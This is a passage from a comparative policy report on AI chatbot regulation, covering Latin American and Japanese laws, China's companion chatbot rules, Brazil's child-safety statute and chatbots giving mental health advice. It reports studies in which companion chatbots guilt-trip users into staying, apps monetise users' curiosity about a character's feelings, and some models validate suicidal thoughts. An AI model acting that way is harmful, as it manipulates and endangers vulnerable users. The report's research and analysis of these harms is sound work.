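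The tools saved reporters time but created extra work for editors, who had to check scripts for invented facts and missing local context. They also handled many African languages and accents badly. Demola Ojo of Arise News said detection software gave only probabilities, and that sometimes only reporters on the ground could establish whether a viral video was real. Participants also worried about the "liar's dividend", a politician's ability to dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake.

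Kenya's media code requires editors to approve AI-assisted material and holds them responsible for a broadcast even if a reporter secretly used a personal chatbot to write the script. Editors need to know about AI use to comply, so newsrooms also need an internal rule requiring reporters to disclose it. The code offers little help when a politician calls a genuine recording fake. The webinar involved large organisations, so its findings may not describe small radio stations or online outlets.

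### Latin America's bills and Peru's regulation

Brazil's main AI bill, number 2338/2023, would place the clearest duties on consumer chatbots among the Latin American proposals discussed here. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, but it does not appear to have become law by 6 December 2026. The Senate's text would give people the right to know in advance that they are dealing with AI. Systems that generate synthetic content would have to include an identifier that helps others check where the content came from. The bill would also ban systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to make them behave in harmful ways.

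The bill would change less about compensation. Harm to consumers would remain under the consumer code, which already makes suppliers strictly liable. In other cases, a judge could shift the burden of proof to the AI company if the victim would struggle too much to obtain the evidence. The largest fine would be 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation or 2% of revenue. Until Congress acts, Brazil relies on general law, its platform ruling, and separate rules for children and elections.

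Peru has an AI law, but it requires little of chatbot companies. Law 31814 of 2023 promotes AI for economic and social development. A regulation issued in September 2025 added more specific rules, which took effect in January 2026. They forbid some uses, including AI that deceptively manipulates people's decisions, and require transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems.

Those bans apply to a general-purpose chatbot in Peru, but the high-risk duties usually do not unless someone uses it for a task such as assessing patients or selecting job applicants. These duties take effect in stages, starting with sectors such as health and education. The regulation has no scale of fines of its own, so a penalty usually depends on another law. Peru also changed its criminal code in 2025 so that using AI can increase the sentence for certain crimes.

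Chile's Chamber of Deputies approved an AI bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. The bill's limited-risk tier would require a chatbot to tell users they are talking to a machine. The bill's ban on unacceptable systems would cover some sexual deepfakes. Chile's new data protection law, which was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, may matter sooner because it creates an agency that can fine companies for misusing personal data.

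Colombia's government proposed a risk-based AI bill in July 2025. The same month, the country adopted a much narrower law that increases the penalty for impersonating someone with AI. It could apply to a fraudster who clones a voice, but not to a company whose chatbot doesn't impersonate anyone. In 2024, the consumer and data protection authority issued instructions on how companies must handle personal data in AI systems. The instructions interpret a binding law, so a chatbot provider that ignored them would be taking a legal risk.

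Mexican legislators have introduced dozens of AI bills, and some legislators want to amend the constitution first so that the federal Congress can pass a general law for the whole country. None of the general bills appears to have passed. Mexico's data protection law applies to chatbots, but a 2025 reform abolished the independent agency that enforced it and gave the task to a government ministry.

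| Country | AI law, bill or policy | Position on 6 December 2026 | Would it bind a general-purpose chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | AI Bill, 2026 | Committee advised the Senate not to proceed | Yes, through disclosure duties |
| Nigeria | Digital economy bill | Apparently not yet law | Probably, through transparency duties |
| South Africa | Draft national AI policy | Withdrawn | No |
| Egypt | National framework and guidelines | Guidance; bills proposed | No |
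| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate; apparently not yet law | Yes |
| Peru | Law 31814 and its regulation | In force, with duties in stages | Mainly through bans on certain uses |
| Chile | AI bill | Passed by the lower house; apparently not yet law | Yes, through a disclosure duty |
| Colombia | Government AI bill | Apparently not yet law | Probably, through transparency duties |
| Mexico | Many separate bills | No general AI law | Depends on the bill |
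| Japan | AI promotion act | In force | Yes, but without penalties |

### Japan's choice not to punish

Japan also has few AI-specific obligations, but its parliament chose this approach. The AI promotion act, passed in May 2025 and fully in force since 1 September that year, set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures. When AI violates people's rights, the government must investigate and can give companies guidance and advice, but the act contains no fines.

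In January 2026, during the dispute over sexualised images from Grok, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked the chatbot. Japan's request did not restrict lawful uses of Grok, and officials did not have to prove an offence before making it. However, X could have refused without facing a penalty under Japan's AI act.

A country without binding AI rules depends on strong laws in other areas. In Japan, for example, defamation, privacy and obscenity laws apply to AI-generated media. Since April 2025, Japan has also required the largest platforms to respond to victims' removal requests, generally within seven days.

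In Japan, an authority has the task of studying AI harms and asking companies to respond. A country that has not legislated on AI may have similar general laws, but often no authority there has this task. The difference matters less to injured users, who still have to sue under ordinary law because an official request to the provider does not compensate them.

### Is general law enough?

Supporters of relying on general law can point to South Africa's ban on simulated intimate images and the Lagos court's privacy ruling, neither of which required lawmakers to predict how video generators would work. A detailed AI statute can become outdated or burden companies with harmless products. The Egyptian digital rights group Masaar, in *Sectoral Governance of AI as an Alternative to a Comprehensive Law*, prefers rules for individual sectors and warns that a hasty comprehensive AI law could reflect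 political and economic interests. Sector rules would also let a health regulator oversee medical chatbots without regulating recipe apps.

General law applies from the first day, but courts can take years to decide what it means, and a provider could release several generations of a chatbot in that time. Kenyan bloggers challenged the country's cybercrime act in 2018, and the Supreme Court still has to hear the appeals.

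The greater weakness is the burden on victims. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot tells people in Nairobi that a certain pharmacist sells fake medicine. The pharmacist may notice only that customers have stopped coming. To sue, she must find someone who saw the answer and kept a copy, identify the company responsible, and probably serve papers on it abroad. The provider has no AI-specific duty to keep the logs she needs. She can also complain to Kenya's data protection commissioner that the provider holds false information about her. This is cheaper than suing and may lead to a correction, but it won't bring back her customers.

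General law works reasonably well against an identifiable person who deliberately misuses AI, but badly when the harm comes from a product's design and the provider has all the evidence. Those cases call for a few specific duties, such as keeping records, telling users they are talking to AI and naming a local contact for complaints.

Governments can sometimes add such duties without a new AI statute. In Kenya, a minister issued a new media code under the existing Media Council Act that included AI rules for journalists. The rules took effect less than three months after publication. A consumer or data protection authority could issue similar rules for chatbots if the law it operates under allowed it, and the duties could be too narrow for prosecutors to use against a reporter.

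## Notices, time limits and other protections for chatbot users

Some governments have given chatbot providers specific duties that general law lacks. The simplest duty is to tell users they are talking to a machine. China also regulates how a companion chatbot may keep people talking, how easily users can leave, and which relationships it may imitate for a child.

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

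Article 11 of Vietnam's AI law requires providers of systems that interact with people to design and run them so that users know they are dealing with AI. The article doesn't specify the wording of a notice or how often it must be repeated, so one clear line at the top of the chat would probably be enough.

In South Korea, operators must give the notice before the user starts. The AI Basic Act's enforcement decree lets them put it on the screen or in the terms of service, which few people read. A user could accept a companion app's terms in January and still be chatting in June without seeing another notice.

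Providers of companion chatbots in China must take effective steps to show users that they are dealing with AI and not a person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them of this with a pop-up or an equally noticeable notice.

Such notices work well against deception. They are less likely to prevent attachment, because most people who open a companion app already know what it is. In a 2018 experiment, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner asked 98 people to discuss their feelings with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. A human wrote all the replies. The participants benefited about equally and felt about as close to the supposed chatbot as to the supposed person. But Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that a label can matter, because people felt less heard by a message once they learned that AI had written it. Both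 experiments used brief exchanges, so they are weak evidence about people who have talked to the same character every night for years.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that repeated reminders could deepen the loneliness of isolated people, who may use a chatbot because they have nobody else to confide in. Their argument is based on earlier research, not a test of reminders, but it raises a problem for China's rule, under which the users who seem most dependent get the pop-up. Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), thinks providers should also encourage these users to spend time with friends and family. That is probably better than a reminder alone, at least for users who have friends and family.

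### Which chatbots China's rules cover

China's companion rules apply only to continuing emotional interaction. Zhang Linghan, the law professor who commented on the labelling rules, told Southern Metropolis Daily that this continuity separates a companion from a tool (*拟人化互动服务之变* (2026)). A recipe chatbot that consoles a user once over a burnt cake would fall outside the rules. One that remembers the user is getting divorced and asks about it every evening is probably a companion.

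Many products lie somewhere between these two. 董 and 汪 criticise "emotional interaction" as too abstract and fear that regulators will spend their limited time on harmless services. They suggest looking for four signs:

1. The chatbot keeps up an exchange with the same user over many turns.
2. It adapts its replies to that user's history.
3. It goes beyond the task to comfort the user or maintain the relationship.
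4. Its main purpose is the relationship and not a task.

A service would not need to show all four. The two scholars would also list typical cases, such as AI pets and non-medical emotional counselling, and exempt video game characters that talk only about the game. This would give developers more certainty, although a game character could lose its exemption if players started confiding in it, even if its code had not changed.

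The rules also don't define "provider", although the December 2025 draft did. A developer whose model runs inside many companion apps therefore can't be sure whether it has to follow the rules itself. 董 and 汪 propose lighter duties for such developers, making them liable for a particular app only if they knew or should have known how it used the model. That seems fair, since the app's operator designs the character and sees the conversations.

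### Dependence, manipulation and payment

Article 8 bans excessive flattery that creates emotional dependence or addiction and damages the user's real relationships. The English versions differ on how much a regulator must prove. Latham & Watkins joins the elements with "and", while China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) uses "or". If a regulator must prove every element, a chatbot could make a user with no friends completely dependent without breaking this ban, because the user would have no relationships to damage.

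Under the same article, providers may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. A companion chatbot that pretends to be ill and asks for money to pay its hospital bill would clearly break this rule. Article 10 adds that providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or create addiction. A regulator could check for such goals in the company's internal targets, such as a bonus for the team that keeps users online longest, without waiting for someone to become addicted.

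None of these articles sets a numerical threshold. Zhang considers this the biggest difficulty, because platforms have no standard for judging when a chatbot is inducing addiction or when a user's feelings call for human help. Xin Yanyan, a Fudan University researcher interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), wants the principles turned into auditable product designs and code. Xin also warns that platforms must protect users without taking away their freedom to decide for themselves. Chatting for five hours a day could be a symptom of addiction in one user and a comfort during a long illness in another.

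Paid features are easier to judge. For *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026), a Beijing Daily reporter tested MiniMax's companion app, Xingye, when the rules took effect. After about ten exchanges with a new character, the app showed a message that its files now held "new secrets", with a hint that they might be about the user. Opening them cost 400 diamonds, the app's currency, or about 4 yuan ($0.60). A record of the character confessing its love cost 200 diamonds.

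The sales method is troubling because it uses the user's curiosity about what the character feels for them. The price itself, 4 yuan for a story, may be reasonable. According to the company's prospectus, Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, had 1.39 million paying users in the first nine months of 2025 and earned $7.56 million from purchases and subscriptions. That averages about $5.40 per paying user, though a few people may have spent far more. The industry analyst Zhang Shule proposes openly priced subscriptions and a temporary ban on apps that start free and then charge to unlock the story.

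### The two-hour reminder and the right to leave

After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to watch the time, in the conversation or in a pop-up. Latham & Watkins lists this rule among the measures for users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's full translation the rule applies to every user.

The reminder doesn't stop the conversation. A user who talks for five hours straight gets two reminders, but may get none if those hours are spread over the day in one-hour sessions. The rules don't define "continuous", so providers have to decide how long a pause resets the clock. The reminder can be part of the dialogue, so a character could deliver it affectionately ("two hours already, it flies when I'm with you") and make the user want to stay. California's companion chatbot law requires a similar reminder every three hours, but only for users the company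 knows are minors, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains.

Some evidence links long chatbot use to harm. In a four-week study of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025, those who used a chatbot most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so lonely participants may simply have chatted more. The study doesn't show that a reminder after two hours would help.

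Article 19 has better evidence behind it. Providers must offer an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by button, voice or keyword. They may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot's reply pressured the user to stay, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. One of the six apps, which focused on wellbeing, never used these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them. Regulators can also check compliance in an afternoon by saying goodbye to a hundred chatbot characters.

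### Children and teenagers

Providers may not offer virtual partners, virtual relatives or other virtual intimate relationships to anyone under 18. Other companion services, such as an AI study friend, are allowed, but a child under 14 needs a parent's or guardian's consent. It is less clear whether a virtual "best friend" that says goodnight every evening counts as an intimate relationship.

Providers must identify minors while protecting their privacy, switch them to a minor mode and give them a way to appeal. The mode must offer time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. A summary protects a teenager's privacy better than a full transcript would, but the rules don't specify how detailed the summary may be.

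Xingye locks minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., which goes further than the rules require. Research on video games raises doubts about whether such limits work. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed billions of hours of play before and after China restricted minors' gaming time in 2019 and found no credible evidence that heavy play fell. Their data did not identify minors, so they could have missed a fall among minors alone.

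The figure that best supports special rules for minors comes from a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center. According to Xinhua, it covered more than 8,500 minors, of whom over 60% had used AI. More than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. Xinhua doesn't explain how the centre chose the participants or worded the question. It is also unclear whether the 20% refers to all the minors (about 1,700) or only to those who had used AI (about 1,000). Either number would be worrying, but a tired 13-year-old might agree with that statement without having withdrawn from anybody, and the survey can't show whether AI caused the feeling.

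### Older people and other vulnerable users

Providers that serve older people must give them guidance on healthy use, display prominent risk warnings and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help. The rules also encourage companies to develop AI companions for older people.

董 and 汪 object that the rules identify vulnerable users only by age. A 35-year-old with a psychotic illness gets the same general protections as any other adult, although a chatbot that agrees with everything could be far more dangerous for that person than for a healthy 70-year-old. They point out that China's Civil Code considers mental condition as well as age in determining legal capacity. Vietnam's AI law likewise forbids using AI to exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, which include people with disabilities and people without legal capacity as well as children and the elderly.

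董 and 汪's solution is the advance risk test mentioned in the section on registration. A provider would use questionnaires and signs in the user's behaviour to decide which features to limit, repeat the test when the behaviour changed, and let users appeal the result to a human reviewer. Users with mental health problems would have to name a contact person and get that person's agreement before using emotional companionship. 董 and 汪 describe the contact as a source of advice and not a barrier, but the contact could block access by refusing. Someone whose family dismisses their depression might have to ask that family for permission. The test would also give a commercial app a record of its users' mental health, although 董 and 汪 would forbid using it for pricing or marketing.

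### Chat records

Article 16 requires providers of companion chatbots to protect chat data with measures such as encryption, let users copy and delete their history, and get explicit consent before sharing the data with anyone else, unless a law provides otherwise. Providers need separate consent to train models on chat data that is sensitive personal information. A parent or guardian must consent to any processing of the personal information of a child under 14.

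Chinese law counts information about health, religion, finances and precise location as sensitive. A provider therefore needs the user's consent to train on a message like "I had noodles because the new antidepressants make me sick", but not on "I had noodles for lunch". Software will often miss sensitive information when people hint at an illness without naming it, so a careful provider would leave whole conversations with companion chatbots out of training or ask every user for consent.

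### What changed after the draft

Between December 2025 and April 2026, the regulators relaxed several rules for adults and made the most important one for minors much stricter.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with a list of excluded services |
| Pop-up that the content is AI-generated | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence | On signs of dependence |
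| After two hours | Pop-up telling the user to pause | Message or pop-up about time spent |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other companions under 14 |
| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
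| A minor's chat history | Guardian may request deletion | No such rule |

*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) noted that the draft could place significant new burdens on companies. Geopolitechs thought the rule requiring separate consent to train on users' chats would be especially burdensome. Most Chinese AI products used chats for training unless the user opted out, and few users would have given separate consent. The final version still lets companies train on most of that data.

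The ban on imitating relatives now effectively covers young users instead of elderly ones. An 80-year-old widow may now talk to an AI version of her late husband, which the draft would have prohibited. This may comfort her, but a character that sounds like a relative could also persuade her to spend money, and the ban on manipulation would protect her only if someone noticed what was happening.

Dropping the guardian's right to delete chats was probably an improvement. Geopolitechs had described a hypothetical 16-year-old whose parents email the platform and erase years of conversations with the teenager's only confidant. Under the final rules, parents can still block a character, which may feel much the same to the teenager but doesn't destroy the record.

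### Features closed and companions lost

Tencent's Yuanbao closed its custom characters on 30 June 2026, two weeks before Doubao and Qwen closed theirs. These characters, which the companies called "agents", were personas for role-play, language practice and story writing, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). The closures did not affect agents that shop or book tickets for a user.

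Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason, according to Chen. Zhang blames the difficulty of checking user-made characters, since a writing assistant could gradually become a companion as it stored more memories. Doubao's scale supports this explanation. In May 2024 it had more than 8 million custom characters and 26 million monthly users, and by June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

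Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, had talked for two years to a Doubao character based on Scaramouche from the video game Genshin Impact, at times for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that the character had pulled her out of "the spiral of self-doubt" and that the platform's decision "effectively ended our relationship". She understood the regulatory reasons for the closure but felt it ignored what users had invested.

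Another user, surnamed Chen, built a character in November 2025 from her ex-boyfriend's personality, habits and recorded voice. By July she and the character had exchanged over 35,000 messages, roughly 150 a day. The character had become an addiction that kept her attached to the past, and she came to value it more than her memories of the real man. Her case would be a good example of why China wanted the rules, but losing the character didn't end her attachment to it. She tried moving it to ByteDance's companion app, Maoxiang, and then paid for a copy on another platform, but neither felt the same.

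Both women are adults, and the rules don't ban companions for adults. ByteDance and Alibaba chose to close the features instead of adding the required protections. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters elsewhere. The rules require much less. Providers must tell users before closing a service, but the text doesn't set a notice period. Doubao gave twelve days' notice. Qwen announced on 4 July that it would disable its human-like and user-created characters on 10 July, and that users would lose access to past conversations. The right to copy chat history took effect on 15 July, too late for most of them.

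Many users moved to other companion apps. Beijing Daily found them discussing how to rebuild their characters on Maoxiang, Xingye and similar apps, some of which were advertising to attract them, and sharing ways around the new apps' restrictions. The closures may therefore have moved the most attached users from general-purpose chatbots to products designed to encourage attachment.

### The first months under the rules

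Some apps changed before the deadline, after Southern Metropolis Daily reported on sexualised characters and age checks that users could skip. EchoMe left the app stores on the instructions of a local internet office in Hangzhou and had not returned by late July. MoMood suspended its service on 21 May. When the newspaper tested MoMood again on 14 July, the app asked users who gave an age under 18 for a guardian's details and offered them only English practice and emotional guidance.

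Other apps had changed little. On 15 July the newspaper found that Miaowu Xiaoshouji had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one presented as a 16-year-old girl (*AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026)). On Xingye, Beijing Daily's reporter could barely see the grey AI notice against the characters' pictures. Many characters under romance tags posed as an older brother, guardian or other family member. The number Xingye gave for reporting harmful content was out of service.

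Regulators had already begun to remove characters. Shanghai's internet office announced on 26 June that it had taken down more than 14,000 non-compliant agents, some of which promoted sports gambling, according to Ma and Zhang. In July the CAC began a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. Its targets include AI characters that produce suggestive content, and inspectors will also check how children enter and leave minors' modes, according to Beijing News in *中央网信办出手，整治诱骗未成年人进行软色情陪聊等乱象* (2026).

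Five weeks after the rules took effect, Beijing News interviewed a girl in her last year of junior high school, whom it calls Zhou Qi, for *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026). She had used one companion app for two years and nine months and had four accounts, three registered as an adult's and one as a minor's. The minor's account offered friendship stories, while the adult accounts mostly offered romance and had no time limit, so the ban on virtual partners for minors had no effect on her. One case doesn't show how common this is, but any age-based rule fails to protect a child who can get an adult account.

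AI toys raise a different problem because their users are obviously children. Jiemian reported in July that most AI toys for minors did not yet meet the rules (*给AI玩具拟人化互动划红线，业内期待在实践中强化可行性* (2026)). A plush rabbit that calls itself a child's little brother may count as a virtual relative, and its maker may have to change the character in toys it has already sold.

### Brazil's law on children online

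Brazil has no rules specifically for companion chatbots, but its Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent (ECA Digital), in force since 17 March 2026, covers digital products that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use. That likelihood depends on how attractive the product is to minors, how easily they can access it, and how much risk it poses to their privacy, safety or development.

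A general-purpose chatbot that helps with homework probably meets this test. In the 2025 national survey TIC Kids Online Brasil, about two thirds of internet users aged 9 to 17 had used generative AI, and about one in ten had talked to it about personal problems or feelings. Companion apps with cartoon characters should be covered too, even if their terms of service restrict them to adults. A legal research chatbot for law firms would not be covered.

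Providers of content or services unsuitable for minors, such as sexual role-play apps, must use a reliable age check each time someone seeks access, and may not simply ask users to state their age. App stores and operating systems must also assess users' ages and pass an age signal to apps. This could make it harder to do what Zhou Qi did, because the phone would report the same age for all four accounts, but it would not help if the phone belonged to her mother.

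The law requires tools that let parents limit their children's time and purchases, with the most protective settings on by default. Providers must avoid design that encourages compulsive use by minors, such as rewards for time spent, autoplay and excessive notifications. A companion that gives a child points for talking every day, or sends "I miss you" messages to bring them back, would be hard to defend. Companies also may not use emotional analysis to target advertising at minors, so a company whose chatbot detects a girl's sadness about her weight could not use it to sell her diet products.

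Chinese law bars providers from offering a 17-year-old girl an AI boyfriend. Brazilian law would probably allow it if the character avoided sexual content, the app had no compulsive design and her parents could limit her use. Brazil's approach leaves more room for ordinary role-play, but requires someone to judge when a design becomes compulsive. Once she turned 18, China's two-hour reminder and exit rule would still protect her, while Brazil's ECA Digital would no longer apply.

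### South Korea, Japan, India and the UAE

None of these four countries appears to have a binding law specifically on companion chatbots as of 6 December 2026. South Korea's general notice applies to companions as well as other generative AI, and its privacy law requires a guardian's consent before a company processes the data of a child under 14. In 2025, its communications regulator issued guidelines on protecting users of generative AI, but they carry no penalties. South Korea has not introduced a curfew for chatbots. Until January 2022, it banned children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m.

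Japan relies mainly on an older parental control. A 2008 law requires mobile phone companies to provide filtering for customers under 18 unless a parent declines it. A filter can block an entire companion app, but it can't remove just the romantic characters from an app that a child also uses for homework.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 could greatly affect companion chatbots for minors. It requires a parent's verifiable consent before companies process the data of anyone under 18, and it generally bans tracking and behavioural monitoring of children. A companion that remembers a teenager's moods from day to day may depend on such tracking or monitoring. Under the November 2025 rules, these duties don't take effect until May 2027.

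The UAE's child digital safety law took effect on 1 January 2026 and gives companies a year to comply. It requires digital platforms to have age checks and parental controls suited to their level of risk, and to obtain a guardian's consent before handling the data of children under 13. The law defines platforms to include smart applications, which probably include chatbot apps. The law doesn't restrict the relationships a chatbot may imitate, so an AI boyfriend for a 15-year-old would be unlawful only if the conversation broke another rule, such as the ban on harmful content for children.

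## Chatbots that give mental health advice

Some people who confide in a chatbot need help with depression, panic attacks or thoughts of suicide. Health laws control who may treat these problems, but most were written for advice given by humans or for software with a medical purpose.

### Few professionals and many users

According to the World Health Organization's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025), the median country has 13.5 specialised mental health workers, such as psychiatrists, nurses and psychologists, per 100,000 people. The median is 67.2 in high-income countries and 1.1 in low-income ones. By WHO region, it is 2.2 in Africa, 4.0 in South-East Asia (which includes India), 4.7 in the Eastern Mediterranean (which includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE), 14.1 in the Western Pacific and 22.2 in the Americas. At the African median, a city of a million people would have 22 such workers for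 adults and about one for children. The survey probably missed some private practitioners, but not enough to explain gaps this large.

Cost is another barrier. In 28% of the countries that answered the question, most patients pay more than half the price of psychological therapy themselves. Chatbots are often free and are available at any hour.

The insurer AXA and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 19,000 adults in 18 countries in January and February 2026. In AXA's *2026 Mind Health Report* (2026), 61% said they already used AI for mental health matters, and the practice was particularly widespread in China, the Philippines and Türkiye. Regular use was much lower, at 29% in the Philippines and 21% across all the countries, according to Daily Tribune's *More Filipinos turn to AI for mental health support* (2026), which cites the same survey.

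A Singaporean survey found a smaller share than AXA's. Ngo (2026), in *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots*, reports that 64% of 3,713 residents used chatbots and 10.2% used them for emotional support or mental health assistance. The 10.2% seems to be a share of chatbot users, because the same list includes 81.2% who use them to look for information, more than the 64% who use them at all. If so, about 6.5% of adults in Singapore use chatbots for this kind of support. Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, puts the figure at 16% for people aged 21 to 35. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference from AXA's result, since AXA's "mental health matters" could include looking up the causes of poor sleep.

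*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) cites a report in which close to 40% of young adults in China depended on AI for emotional connection every day. The report came from the research arm of Soul, a social networking app, so it may describe people who already spend a lot of time online.

Actual conversations are better evidence of how people use chatbots than surveys. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. By early 2026, users were mainly expressing feelings, statements or reflections in roughly a fifth of conversations, up from a few percent three years earlier. This share also rose within individual users' conversations, by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first and last three active months. The participants were online gig workers who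 agreed to share their history for pay. The category also includes greetings and religious reflections, so it does not measure how many participants were mentally ill.

One of the researchers also read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that people rarely just vented. Someone would describe a long-distance relationship at length and then ask for advice, or list symptoms and then ask what a new medicine does. A law that sorts chatbots into tools and companions will be hard to apply to conversations like these, because people are using the chatbot as both.

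### How chatbots answer people in distress

The company Scale AI tested 25 leading models for *DistressBench* (2026). Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 English conversations and the criteria for a good reply to each. The best model met 88.4% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Replies written by clinicians scored 98.7%.

The models were better at noticing a crisis than at helping. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as directing the person to a particular service. The median model met 46.0% of the criteria for calming the situation, while the strongest met 74.6%. Since one company already sells a model that is much better at this than the median, a regulator could reasonably expect others to improve.

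Chatbots can respond well at the start of a long conversation and badly later. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts and gave four general-purpose models the same opening message. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in their first reply. By the eleventh exchange, Gemini 3.1 Pro was describing her wish to escape as a desire for peace and suggesting distractions, without mentioning her safety or any source of help. Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines but also validated the suicidal thoughts. The researchers chose these single examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often each model fails.

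Chatbots find it especially difficult to assess suicide risk from ambiguous messages. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) reviewed eleven studies and found that chatbots broadly agreed with experts when the risk was very low or very high, but consistently failed to distinguish between the intermediate levels. Someone who writes that life isn't worth living is often at one of those levels.

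A cautious chatbot can also fail users. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), therapists found that an open model, OLMo-2-32b, appeared to withdraw from users as they disclosed more risk factors. A provider might regard such replies as safe because they contain nothing harmful, but the user may feel that the chatbot is backing away as other people have.

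### Distress in other languages

Most of these tests were in English, although people often switch language when the subject is personal. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of Indian users, 31% of expressive conversations were in a language other than English, compared with 11% of conversations about tasks.

General safety tests suggest that protection is weaker in languages other than English, though the gap may have narrowed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text, even when the user wasn't trying to get it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, though this depended on the type of harm. Neither result is specifically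 about suicide.

Research on mental health in these languages has only started to catch up. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) compared how well models detect depression or suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai text, but a model that detects them may still reply badly. *EMPATH* (2026) is closer to what a regulator would need because it tests complete emotional-support services in Mexican Spanish, including any safeguards the company has built around the model. It focuses on a specific country because helplines, idioms and indirect ways of expressing distress differ from those in English.

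The helpline number is the easiest part of mental health advice for a chatbot to get wrong, because it differs by country. It is 14416 in India, 188 in Brazil and 109 in South Korea. People in these countries can't use the American number, 988.

### When advice becomes regulated care

Mental health advice can come under health law in three ways.

Medical device law applies to software with a medical purpose, which the maker largely determines through its labels, instructions and advertising. An app sold to treat depression is usually a device and needs approval or registration. Singapore Law Watch's *Your first responder for mental health could be a chatbot with limits* explains that Singapore regulates software as a medical device when it claims clinical functions, but has no specific standard for mental health chatbots. In Britain, a health minister told parliament in January 2026 that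 publicly available applications such as ChatGPT and Character AI are not regulated as medical technologies when the National Health Service has not deployed them (Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health* (2026)).

Licensing law applies to people who practise a profession. Some countries reserve certain treatments for licensed professionals, and others, soon including Singapore, only protect job titles. According to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Framework and Consumer Safeguards for Psychology and Counselling Services* (2026), only registered psychologists will be able to use titles in five specialisms, including clinical and counselling psychology. Unregistered practitioners may continue to offer counselling under other titles and won't have to disclose that they are unregistered. A company that called its chatbot a "clinical psychologist" would be taking a legal risk, but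 calling it a "wellbeing coach" would probably be safe.

Telehealth rules apply when a professional treats a patient remotely. They typically require a licensed professional, the patient's consent and a medical record.

Suppose a user describes months of low mood to Lotus, the general-purpose chatbot from the section on registration, whose terms of service state that it does not provide medical advice. Lotus suggests a daily routine based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for depression. Lotus is probably not a medical device because its maker sells it for general use. No person has practised psychology, and there is no telehealth consultation because no professional is involved. The user has received much the same advice a therapist might give, but without a licence, an approval or a record.

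If the company advertised Lotus as "therapy in your pocket", a device regulator could treat the advertisement as evidence of a medical purpose, even if the terms of service disclaimed one. The regulatory gap is widest for companies that don't mention mental health and let users discover that use themselves.

### What health authorities and professional councils cover

India has the most direct rule. Its Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020 forbid AI-based platforms from counseling patients or prescribing medicine. Software may assist a doctor, but the doctor must deliver the advice. However, this part of the guidelines covers platforms that connect patients with doctors, and the penalty is a blacklist that stops doctors from using the platform. That penalty would not affect a general-purpose chatbot, because doctors don't see patients through it.

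China has a similar rule for online medical care. Its 2022 regulations forbid AI software from replacing doctors in diagnosis and treatment, and its Mental Health Law allows psychotherapy only in medical institutions. These rules would also apply to a companion app that claimed to treat depression, but not to one that only offers comfort.

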